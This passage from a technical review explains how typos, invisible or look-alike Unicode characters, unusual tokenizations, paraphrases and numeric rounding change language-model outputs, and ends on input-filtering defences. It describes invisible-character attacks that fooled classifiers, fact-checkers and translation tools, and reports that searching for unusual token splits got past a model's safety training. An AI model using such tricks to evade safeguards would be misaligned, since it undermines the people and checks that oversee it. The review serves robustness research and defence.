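| n + g | you, ng | you, n, e, g |
| n + e | you, ng | you, ne, g |
| you + ng | young | you, ne, g |
| ne + g | young | you, neg |

The extra "e" in "youneg" separates "n" from "g", so the tokenizer never forms "ng" and can't build the single token "young". The model receives the embeddings for "you" and "neg" instead. These tokens rarely occur together, though neither is especially rare on its own, and the later layers have to work out the intended word from the combination.

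At this stage, a typing error inside a word changes only that word's tokens, because tokens do not cross the spaces between words (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*).

### Characters that a reader does not notice

Some edits change the tokens without changing how the text looks. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tests how well GPT models understand program code, describes four kinds. In each invented example below, the reader sees the word "nine".

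| Edit | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | "nine" with a Cyrillic "і" in place of the Latin "i" |
| Invisible character | "ni", a character with no width (U+200C), "ne" |
| Reordering | a code that displays text from right to left (U+202E), "enin" |
| Deletion | "ninx", a backspace (U+0008), "e" |

The invisible character stops the tokenizer from joining "ni" to "ne", just as the extra "e" kept "n" and "g" apart. The reordering code does more damage because the model receives the letters backwards.

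Boucher and colleagues used these methods to make sentences that looked unchanged but fooled programs that label text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) tested the attack on fact-checking systems and attributed its effect mainly to broken tokenization. If the tokenizer's vocabulary lacks a character, the tokenizer either replaces the affected text with an "unknown" token or splits the word into the wrong pieces. An unknown token does more harm because it removes the letters. In these tests, the search often hid the names and main verbs that the claim depended on.

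Many newer tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any character without an unknown token. An invisible character inserted into a word still splits it, but the model receives all of the word's letters.

*Fall of Giants* (2021) used only zero-width characters and found 24 that could disrupt tokenization. *Invisible Threats* (2023) reports that this attack made an older version of Google Translate and other commercial tools give wrong results.

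### The same letters in different tokens

Researchers can also change the tokens without changing any characters. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin" (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). The tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, so a person typing into a chatbot can't choose another split. To use one, researchers have to bypass the tokenizer and give the model the tokens directly.

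Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-trained models on 20 tests, splitting the text either at random into pieces smaller than the standard tokens or into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

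Zheng and colleagues call the models surprisingly robust because none was trained specifically to handle such splits. That description fits Qwen, but the percentages overstate OLMo's robustness because many of the tests are multiple-choice. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, OLMo's score fell from 77.0 to 32.4 when the input was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing among four options would score about 25, so OLMo lost most of its advantage over guessing.

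Geh and colleagues tested three small models on 15 questions. At each distance from the standard way of splitting the text into tokens, they drew 128 random splits and measured the average accuracy. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, which suggests that splits close to the standard one keep most of the meaning. They also found that searching for particular splits could get past a model's safety training.

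*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models as surprisingly brittle to unusual splits. It cites the results of Zheng and colleagues once as evidence that random splits reduce performance, and elsewhere as evidence that models are robust. Both descriptions are accurate, because the models lose some accuracy but keep most of it.

The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the task. In tests by Steger and colleagues, random splits reduced the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. An 8-billion-parameter version lost only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general tests, even with three extra splits for every original token. It lost 11.5 points on a set of puzzles about the letters in words.

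Splitting text into unusual tokens can also improve the answers. Llama 3.1 normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, the model's score on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting program code into single characters raised its score on describing the code from 68.6% to 82.9%. The text was identical in each comparison, so the choice of tokens can change an answer.

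### Understanding the word but writing nonsense

A model can recognise an input and still give a bad output. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 single words split in unusual ways and asked it to repeat them. The instruction-trained version got 92.0% right, and the base version, which lacked that training, got 90.8%.

They also showed the models a real misspelling and a correctly spelt word split into tokens in an unusual way, and asked which was misspelt. The instruction-trained version was right 55.8% of the time and the base version 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models could recognise a word split this way but couldn't reliably tell it from a misspelt one.

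When a request was split into single characters, base models wrote almost unreadable text with words such as "haviin", though some of it was relevant to the request. Instruction-trained models wrote fluent replies. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model continues the text in the same style, including its apparent mistakes, whereas instruction training makes a model reply in its own style.

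To test this, they trained a small Llama model on instructions in several ways. After ordinary instruction training, 78.6% of the words it wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. When they left out the markers that separate the user's request from the reply, the share fell to 7.0%. A simple "Question" and "Answer" format worked as well as the usual chat markers. This causal evidence supports the idea that the model needs a clear boundary between request and reply, but it doesn't directly show that a base model is imitating mistakes.

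### Tokens that training left out

A few tokens cause problems because they almost never appeared in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's training data, it gets its own token but the model learns little about it.

The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave its name to a study by Land and Bartolo (2024), *Fishing for Magikarp*. They looked for such tokens in three steps:

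1. They checked the vocabulary for tokens that the tokenizer could never produce from ordinary text and set these aside.
2. They ranked the rest by their embeddings. In many models, each training step shrinks the embeddings slightly, so the numbers for a token that never appears end up close to zero. Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing, and for these Land and Bartolo measured how closely each embedding resembled those of tokens known to be unused.
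3. They took the most suspicious 2% and asked the model to repeat each token. A token counted as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10 confirmed cases, probably because its tokenizer and model were trained on the same data. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, which have much larger vocabularies, had 556 and 3,161 respectively.

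A single document can create such tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, a model for program code, to a file that showed how long a variable name could be.

Many of these tokens produced erratic output from OpenAI models older than GPT-4o. When asked to repeat one, a model would write something else and then fail to identify the difference, or it would start repeating itself. One character appeared to make the GPT-4o models end their text. Some tokens also caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none of those tested did in the Claude 3 family. These models are now old, and each new tokenizer has its own set of under-trained tokens.

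Tokenizers usually split ordinary misspellings into common tokens, so under-trained tokens can explain only a small share of the failures caused by typing errors. But an edit can occasionally produce an under-trained token. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model, has one for the last four characters of 早稲田大学 ("Waseda University"). In its training text, these characters would normally appear as part of the full name. If someone left out the first character, the tokenizer could produce this token, which hardly ever occurred in training.

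### Why scrambled words keep most of their information

In the 2017 translation tests, shuffling the letters of every word made the output almost useless. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, asked how much information such scrambling destroys. They kept the first and last letters of each word and put the inner ones in alphabetical order, so "people" became "pelope". Words become ambiguous only when they share the same first, last and inner letters, such as "form" and "from".

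By one count, only 1,372 of the roughly 1.09 million different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, become indistinguishable from another word when their inner letters move (0.12%). The share rises to 1.27% if the end letters move too. These figures understate how often the problem occurs in ordinary text, because the ambiguous words include very common ones such as "from", "there" and "could".

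Context usually resolves the ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo removed the ambiguous word from each sentence and had BERT, an older language model that fills in gaps, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly in 96.6% of about 2.55 million sentences. It did badly when both words fitted similar contexts. For example, it recovered "spectre" rather than "sceptre" only 39% of the time. The rest of each sentence was spelt normally, so the experiment shows that context can identify a missing word but doesn't show that BERT can read scrambled text.

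The researchers then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal text and two on scrambled text. The table shows their average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after the same amount of training.

| Training text | Average score | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters in alphabetical order | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| All letters in alphabetical order | 0.694 | 0.072 |

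With four times as much training, the model trained on words with their end letters in place reached 0.709, but the model trained on fully sorted words didn't improve. This suggests that moving the end letters permanently loses some information.

Alphabetical sorting always scrambles a word in the same way, which makes the task easier than reading real misspellings. The new tokenizer kept "pelope" as one token, so the model could learn it like any other word. The training experiment therefore shows that a model can learn language without the normal letter order, but not how a model trained on normal spelling would recognise a scrambled word it had never seen.

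Sperduti and Moreo did not test models that write text, but they cite a 2023 study in which Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled heavily scrambled text well. The older translation models received the same kind of information but couldn't use it, so the difference probably comes from what the models had learned.

### Neurons that respond to misspellings

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that recover the intended word. They tested Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on a task in which the model reads a definition, such as "a young swan", and names the word, "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly when the spelling was normal.

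In one study, researchers used gradients to find the most important words in a definition and inserted a random letter or digit into one or more of them, so the errors were more damaging than randomly placed typos. With one error, Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 93% for the one with 9 billion and 95% for the one with 27 billion.

The researchers then measured the activity of each neuron, a single number that the model computes inside a layer. They compared three versions of the text:

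- normal spelling, as in "young";
- a misspelling, as in "you" and "neg";
- normal spelling in an unusual split, as in "y" and "oung".

The third version has as many tokens as the misspelt one, so it helps separate the effect of the spelling from the effect of having more tokens. The score for each neuron was

score = activity on misspelt text − max( activity on normal text, activity on unusual splits )

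Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons". All the models had many of them in the middle layers. Gemma also had many in the early layers, while Llama and Qwen had more in the late ones. When Gemma answered a misspelt definition correctly, more of the active typo neurons were in the layers just before the middle than when it failed.

These patterns are correlations. A neuron may be active because it helps recover the word or because the misspelling disturbed it, and Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two.

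Switching off the typo neurons by setting their values to zero provided causal evidence. The table shows the accuracy of the Gemma 2 models before and after.

| Model | Normal spelling | One misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 100% → 84% | 86% → 73% |
| 9 billion parameters | 100% → 93% | 93% → 90% |
| 27 billion parameters | 100% → 96% | 95% → 91% |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the typo neurons matter for the task. But switching off the typo neurons reduced accuracy on normal text at least as much as on misspelt text in all three models. If these neurons mainly repaired misspellings, accuracy should have fallen more on misspelt text. They probably help the model recognise words in general, which Tsuji and colleagues also consider possible.

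The evidence for a repair role is weaker for attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each position draws on the others. With misspelt text, the heads that changed most spread their attention more widely, which is consistent with the model using context to identify the word. In the largest Gemma model, however, these heads don't seem to be the most important for accuracy. Switching them off reduced accuracy on misspelt text from 95% to 67%, while switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 33%. Each experiment was run only once, though, and the random set may have included some especially important heads.

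### What tokenization cannot explain

A rough comparison suggests that unusual tokens are only part of the reason typing errors do harm. Randomly splitting correctly spelt text into unusual tokens throughout lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 6.6% on average. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, Qwen models' scores fell by 5.6% in English with only one typing error for every ten words. The tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a few misspellings seem to do about as much damage as unusual splits in most words. A misspelling also removes or changes letters, so the model has less reliable information for recovering the word.

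Tokenization is an even poorer explanation for why a model's answer changes when its input is paraphrased. A careful paraphrase uses correctly spelt words that the tokenizer splits in the normal way. Its token sequence differs from the original's, as it would for any two sentences. To explain why the model responds differently to the paraphrase and the original, researchers have to look at what it computes from the tokens.

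### Tracing a change of wording through the layers

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) did this in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*. They gave four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models up to 239 policy statements and asked how strongly they agreed with each, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the statements in six ways. Two of these reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or by using an opposite. The other four were meant to preserve it:

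- a change between active and passive voice;
- a sentence beginning "It is ... that";
- a sentence beginning "What ... is";
- a verb replaced by a verb and a noun, such as "request" by "make a request for".

Each model answered every version 30 times with some random variation. The table shows how far the average answer typically moved on the seven-point scale, based on the variances the study reports.

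| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "It is ... that" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "What ... is" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Verb and noun | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With 30 answers per version, random variation would account for only about a tenth of a point. Answers from the larger model in each family shifted less. But some of the shift may reflect a real difference in meaning, because "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests that they should not be able to request something else, which the plain statement doesn't.

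Huang and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer ended up on the wrong side of the scale. This means switching between agreement and disagreement when a rewrite preserves the meaning, or staying on the same side when a rewrite reverses it. The models' highest error rates for a single kind of rewrite ranged from 14.3% for the largest Qwen model to 27.0% for the smallest Gemma model. Reversed meanings generally caused more errors than preserved ones. The count left out pairs in which either answer was close to neutral. Larger models gave more near-neutral answers, which may partly explain their lower error rates.

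To find where in the network these shifts could be undone, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on the original statement and saved its internal numbers.
2. They ran it on the rewritten statement.
3. During the second run, they replaced the numbers at one point in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much closer the answer came to the original.

They made the replacement only at the last position in the prompt, just before the model gives its score. At each layer they tried the output of the attention part, the output of the part that contains the neurons, and the output of the layer as a whole. The measure of success was

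restoration = 1 − (distance from original answer after replacement / distance before replacement)

The distance depends on how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far. If the original statement always gets a 6 and the rewritten one a 4, the distance is 2. If a replacement changes the 4 to a 5, the distance falls to 1 and the restoration is 0.5. A restoration of 1 means the replacement fully restores the original answer.

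Replacing whole-layer outputs in the middle and late layers restored the original answer best. Replacing only the attention or neuron output had a much weaker effect. In the larger models, it mostly moved answers towards neutral instead of restoring the original view.

This experiment is causal, because the researchers changed the model's internal numbers and this changed the answer. Replacement in the last layer is guaranteed to work, since the model computes its score directly from that layer's output at the last position. But replacement already worked well in the middle layers, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the information that determines the answer has reached the end of the prompt by then.

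The result doesn't show where the shift begins. The wording could affect an earlier layer at the position of a particular word, and attention could then carry the effect to the last position. Replacements only at the last position would miss that earlier step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found places where the answer could be restored, not where the change began.

The patching evidence on paraphrases is also narrower than the number of models suggests. For the two larger models, the experiments covered only statements with reversed meanings where the model had correctly changed its answer, so they trace a normal response to a new meaning rather than a fault. The evidence on meaning-preserving rewrites comes from the two 4-billion-parameter models, and for Qwen it covers only the sentences beginning "It is ... that".

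## Why a small change can grow: the mathematics of step-by-step generation

The patching experiments showed where in the network a changed answer could be restored, but not how a small difference in the input leads to a different text. Some of the difference's growth happens within a single step, as the network turns embeddings into logits. A slight change in the logits can then make the model choose a different token, which becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards.

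### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained growth within a step with a simple sum. Suppose that a model computes a score by multiplying each input number by a weight w and adding the results. If an attacker changes the input numbers by small amounts η, the score changes by

w · η = w_1 × η_1 + w_2 × η_2 + ... + w_n × η_n

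The attacker may change each number by at most ε. The best choice is to add ε where the weight is positive and subtract it where the weight is negative, so that every term raises the score. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

ε × m × n

Ten tokens with embeddings of 512 numbers give the attacker 5,120 numbers to change. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.1 and the attacker changes each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds 0.001, and together they add 5.12. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is 0.01 × 0.1 × √5,120, or about 0.07, some 70 times smaller. This is why a deliberate perturbation can fool a model that random noise of the same size often barely affects.

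The evidence for this argument comes from images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the direction most harmful to the classifier raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to make a much larger network mislabel a photograph.

As the gradient attacks on translation and dialogue models showed, an attacker who has to use real words can't make such small changes.

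*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. If the linear explanation were right, an input and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. Instead, they lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Small changes can still add up in such a network, but this does not fully explain why it is vulnerable.

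For very small changes, the linear description works well in at least one language model. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly changed the embedding of one token in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, it was almost exactly proportional to the initial change. A word swap is a far larger change, so this proportionality may not hold for it.

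### Why the known bounds do not reassure

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function can enlarge any change to its input. As Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, define it, a function f has the bound K if, for all inputs x_1 and x_2,

distance between f(x_1) and f(x_2) ≤ K × distance between x_1 and x_2

A small K would guarantee some stability. Suppose the two highest logits differ by 1 and K is 10. An edit can raise one logit while lowering the other, so the gap between them can change by at most √2 × 10 times the distance the embeddings move. An edit that moves the embeddings by less than about 0.07 therefore cannot change which of the two tokens has the higher logit.

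*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that, for the standard form of attention, no constant K guarantees that the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. Attention takes a weighted average, and the weights depend on the embeddings, so a small change in one embedding can shift weight from one token to another. The farther apart the other embeddings are, the more this shift changes the average, and attention puts no limit on how far apart they can be.

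Most transformers have normalisation layers that keep the embeddings within a fixed size, so the sensitivity of attention is bounded for the inputs it actually receives. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the embeddings. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that it grows no faster than √n for a text of n tokens. In BERT and GPT-2, the sensitivity measured on real text grew only like the fourth root of n. For a text 16 times as long, the proven limit is four times as high, but the measured sensitivity only doubles. The paper also constructs embeddings for which the sensitivity does grow like √n, so a much lower limit can't hold for every possible input.

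Bounds on how much each layer can enlarge a change become far looser when researchers combine them for a whole network. The simplest method multiplies the layers' bounds, which assumes that each layer enlarges the change it receives from the previous one by the maximum possible factor. With 24 layers and a bound of 10 for each, the combined bound is 10^24.

Newhouse and colleagues tried to keep this number small by limiting the weights during training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. In the example with two logits, that bound would guarantee stability only for edits smaller than about 10^-264, and every possible edit to a text is larger than that.

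A bound this large does not show whether a model is fragile or robust. On a test batch, the largest number inside the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model with this bound operates far from the worst case. Small bounds can be useful where a model still performs well enough with them. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, and the one with a bound of 15.2 withstood attacks better than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

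### A near tie and a different word

Even a tiny change in the logits can change the output, because greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. Suppose a model has written "The ferry" and gives "leaves" a logit of 2.1 and "departs" a logit of 2.0. If an edit to the prompt shifts the difference between them by 0.2 in favour of "departs", then "departs" leads by 0.1 and the model writes it instead.

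If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "leaves" would have fallen from 52.5% to 47.5%. The model's scores have hardly moved, but the output has changed. If the logits had been 4.1 and 2.0, the same edit would not have changed the output. The damage from an edit therefore depends on both how far it moves the logits and how many near ties occur during generation.

This threshold is less sharp when the model draws tokens at random, because the edit then lowers the chance of "leaves" by five percentage points instead of ruling the word out.

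### Two hundred chances to diverge

A long answer gives an edit many chances to change a word. If each step has a 1% chance of such a switch, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

or 87%. For an answer of 20 tokens, it is only 18%.

This calculation assumes that the chance is the same at every step and that the steps are independent, but neither is likely to be true. Suppose that half of all edits never cause a switch and the other half have a 2% chance of causing one at each step. The average is still 1% per step, but the chance of at least one switch in 200 steps falls from 87% to 49%. The 87% illustrates how small risks accumulate, but a real figure has to be measured.

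After the first switch, one run continues from "The ferry leaves" and the other from "The ferry departs". Their inputs now differ by a whole token in the most recent part of the text. This difference can cause further switches, which can cause more.

But different wording doesn't always change the answer. Both runs could continue with "the north pier at nine" and give a passenger the same information. If only one first switch in ten led to a different answer, the 87% chance of a switch would mean about a 9% chance of a changed answer. The risk is greater when the first different token is "No" instead of "Yes", or a wrong number that later steps in a calculation depend on.

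### Different answers without any edit

Because computers round numbers, greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, when in theory it should always give the same one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the differences to the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

One of their examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, this format can store only numbers about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to about 1.0078. The order in which such numbers are added depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (the number of requests they handle together), none of which users of a public chatbot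 control.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. At one point where two answers diverged, the probabilities in one run were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other run, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". These probabilities imply that rounding moved the difference between the two words' logits by about 0.12, more than half the shift in the ferry example.

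The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different texts across the 12 runs in BF16 for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. In FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much more finely, it did so for only 2.2%.

The table compares this model with one that does not write long reasoning. It shows the standard deviation across the 12 runs in BF16.

| Model | Accuracy, MATH500 | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Answer length, AIME'24 |
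|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 points | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 points | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |

The reasoning model's larger variation fits the idea that more steps give a small change more chances to grow, since it could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other model only 2,048. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, average accuracy hardly varied although almost every text differed somewhere, so either many of the differences were harmless or the gains and losses cancelled out.

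Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured how often rounding changes the final answer. The test ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8. Changing the batch size altered 2.3% of the answers.

The figure was higher, between 10% and 22%, for three reasoning models that drew tokens at random, even though Jones used the same random draws for both batch sizes. All 132 changed answers were on problems where at least one of the two runs reached a length limit, and none were among the 477 cases where both runs finished. This suggests that models often reach the same answer through different wording. But 17% of answers still changed when one model was rerun with a higher limit, and Jones warns that the rate for completed reasoning remains unknown.

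Any claimed effect of an edit has to exceed this baseline. The paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding, which does not rule out differences caused by rounding. They found a mismatch rate of 2% to 3% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, close to the 2.3% that Jones measured without rewording. The rate for GPT-3.5 was well above that, at 13%. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that very small effects need a control.

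Researchers can control for rounding by repeating the unedited prompt, as Gourabathina and colleagues did to control for random sampling. With an open model, they can also compute in FP32, but this takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of texts differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

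### What the chaos studies measured

Two studies from 2026 use chaos theory to describe how small differences grow in language models. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within limits, but nearby starting points move apart exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast:

difference after t steps ≈ initial difference × e^(λt)

If λ is 0.1 per token, a difference of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 69 tokens. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks.

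Jaca and colleagues studied ordinary text generation with greedy decoding, using the same small DeepSeek model as for their layer measurements. They left the words of the prompt unchanged and added a random change to its embeddings, with a total length of 0.00025 to 0.0005. In the 16-bit format they used, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the experiment is more like the rounding tests than a test of typing errors.

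In about 90% of the comparisons, the changed and unchanged runs produced the same tokens at first. The difference was visible only in the model's internal numbers, where it sometimes shrank. At some point the runs chose different tokens and then separated quickly. The exponential formula fitted these jumps poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable overall value for λ. They still regard the results as signs of chaos, but the same pattern can arise without exponential growth if a hidden difference persists until two tokens are almost equally likely, changes which one is chosen, and so affects the tokens that follow.

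A further experiment gives causal evidence about how the difference travels. Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to:

- With a window of one token, the runs never diverged, because no information could pass from the prompt to later positions.
- With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately.
- With medium windows, they never diverged. Both runs wrote the same tokens until the altered prompt had dropped out of the window, after which they had identical input.
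- With long windows, they diverged again, but later.

Attention therefore carries the difference forward. These results about generated text come mainly from one small model.

Jones studied a different process. At each step, the program averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this "soft token" back into the model instead of choosing one token. If "leaves" has a probability of 60% and "departs" 40%, the soft token is 0.6 times the embedding of "leaves" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "departs". In the main experiments, each soft token replaces the previous one, so the model sees only a fixed prompt and one soft token. Jones states that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system.

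To estimate λ, Jones followed two copies of the loop whose soft tokens started about a millionth apart. Some settings led to repeating text such as "is it is it", and others led to chaos. Chaos appeared in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, though not in every model at every setting. In the smallest model, the largest exponents were between 0.62 and 0.85 per step, depending on the prompt. An exponent of 0.7 means that a small difference roughly doubles with every step.

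Jones also derived how much one step enlarges a small difference. The growth depends on how the network responds and on how the probability is spread over tokens with different embeddings. With two candidates, this spread is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the first, which gives 0.25 at an exact tie and about 0.01 when one candidate has 99%. For the same two tokens and the same temperature, a near tie therefore enlarges a difference about 25 times as much. This effect is a smooth version of the threshold in ordinary decoding.

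Jones proved that the loop cannot be chaotic above a certain temperature, but this bound is also too loose to be useful. For the smallest model, the limit was at least 2,700, while the highest temperature at which Jones found chaos without altering the model's internal state was about 1.9.

There is little evidence that this kind of chaos causes errors in ordinary answers. When Qwen2.5-7B used a published soft-token method on the 256 GSM8K problems, changing the batch size altered 21% of its answers, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy decoding. But it still altered 17.6% when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, so the averaging was probably not the main cause. The procedure also solved only 22% to 30% of the problems, compared with 89% for ordinary decoding.

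In another test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 4,000 multiplication problems in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 7.1 points lower on prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

### Low sensitivity on average

Transformers also have a tendency that works against reacting strongly to small changes. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies functions that take a string of ones and zeros and return one value. When such a function has two possible outputs, its sensitivity at a string is the number of symbols that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length.

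The table gives values for three of their examples with strings of 101 symbols.

| Function | What it reports | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | 101 | 101 |
| MAJORITY | Whether there are more ones than zeros | about 8 | 51 |
| FIRST | The first symbol | 1 | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, a transformer can compute a function as sensitive as PARITY only if its parameters are set so precisely that a tiny random change to them produces a substantially different function. Training is unlikely to find such parameters, so it tends to produce functions that depend less on each input symbol.

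Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on a random function's outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten symbols, then had the models predict the remaining outputs. The completed functions had a lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was larger when the models had seen fewer examples.

Writing out intermediate steps makes sensitive functions easier to compute. To compute PARITY, a model can go through the string and record after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is even. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one new symbol. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites this result to explain why written reasoning helps transformers with such problems. But because each entry feeds into the next, one wrong entry makes every later entry wrong until the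 model makes another mistake.

The theory describes transformers that read a very long input all at once and compute a function with a single output value, so it does not directly cover chatbots. Hahn and Rofin leave its extension to models that write sequences as an open problem. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found lower sensitivity in more robust models. This is some evidence that the idea matters for robustness, although the finding is a correlation.

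A function with low average sensitivity can also be very fragile on particular inputs. For MAJORITY with 101 symbols, no single flip changes the output on about 84% of strings. On the other 16%, ones and zeros are almost equal in number, and flipping any of the 51 symbols in the majority changes the output. A random flip of a random string therefore changes the output only about 8% of the time, but an attacker who can choose both the string and the flip can succeed every time. These nearly balanced strings resemble near ties between logits, where a small change in the right direction is enough to change the output.

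Low sensitivity can be a fault when a small edit should change the answer. For example, the models that Huang and colleagues tested on policy statements sometimes kept the same side when a rewrite reversed the meaning.

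## Experiments with defences

Developers can add defences before the input reaches the model, in the model's design, during training or when the model answers. Most defences reduce accuracy or add computing time, and a defence against one kind of perturbation often gives little protection against another.

### Cleaning and filtering the input

A spell-checker can correct a misspelling before the tokenizer breaks the word into pieces. In the 2017 translation tests, Google's spell-checker recovered only part of the lost quality in German and none in Czech. A spell-checker that processes one word at a time also misses errors that form another real word, such as "form" for "from", and it may wrongly change rare names and technical terms.

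Character normalisation deals with edits that a reader can't see. A program replaces look-alike letters with standard ones, deletes invisible characters and carries out any backspaces, so that the model receives the text as a person sees it. The rules need exceptions because the zero-width character U+200C is part of normal Persian spelling, and replacing every Cyrillic "е" with a Latin one would corrupt Russian text.

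A filter can also reject improbable text. It runs a language model over the input, computes

perplexity = exp( −average log probability per token )

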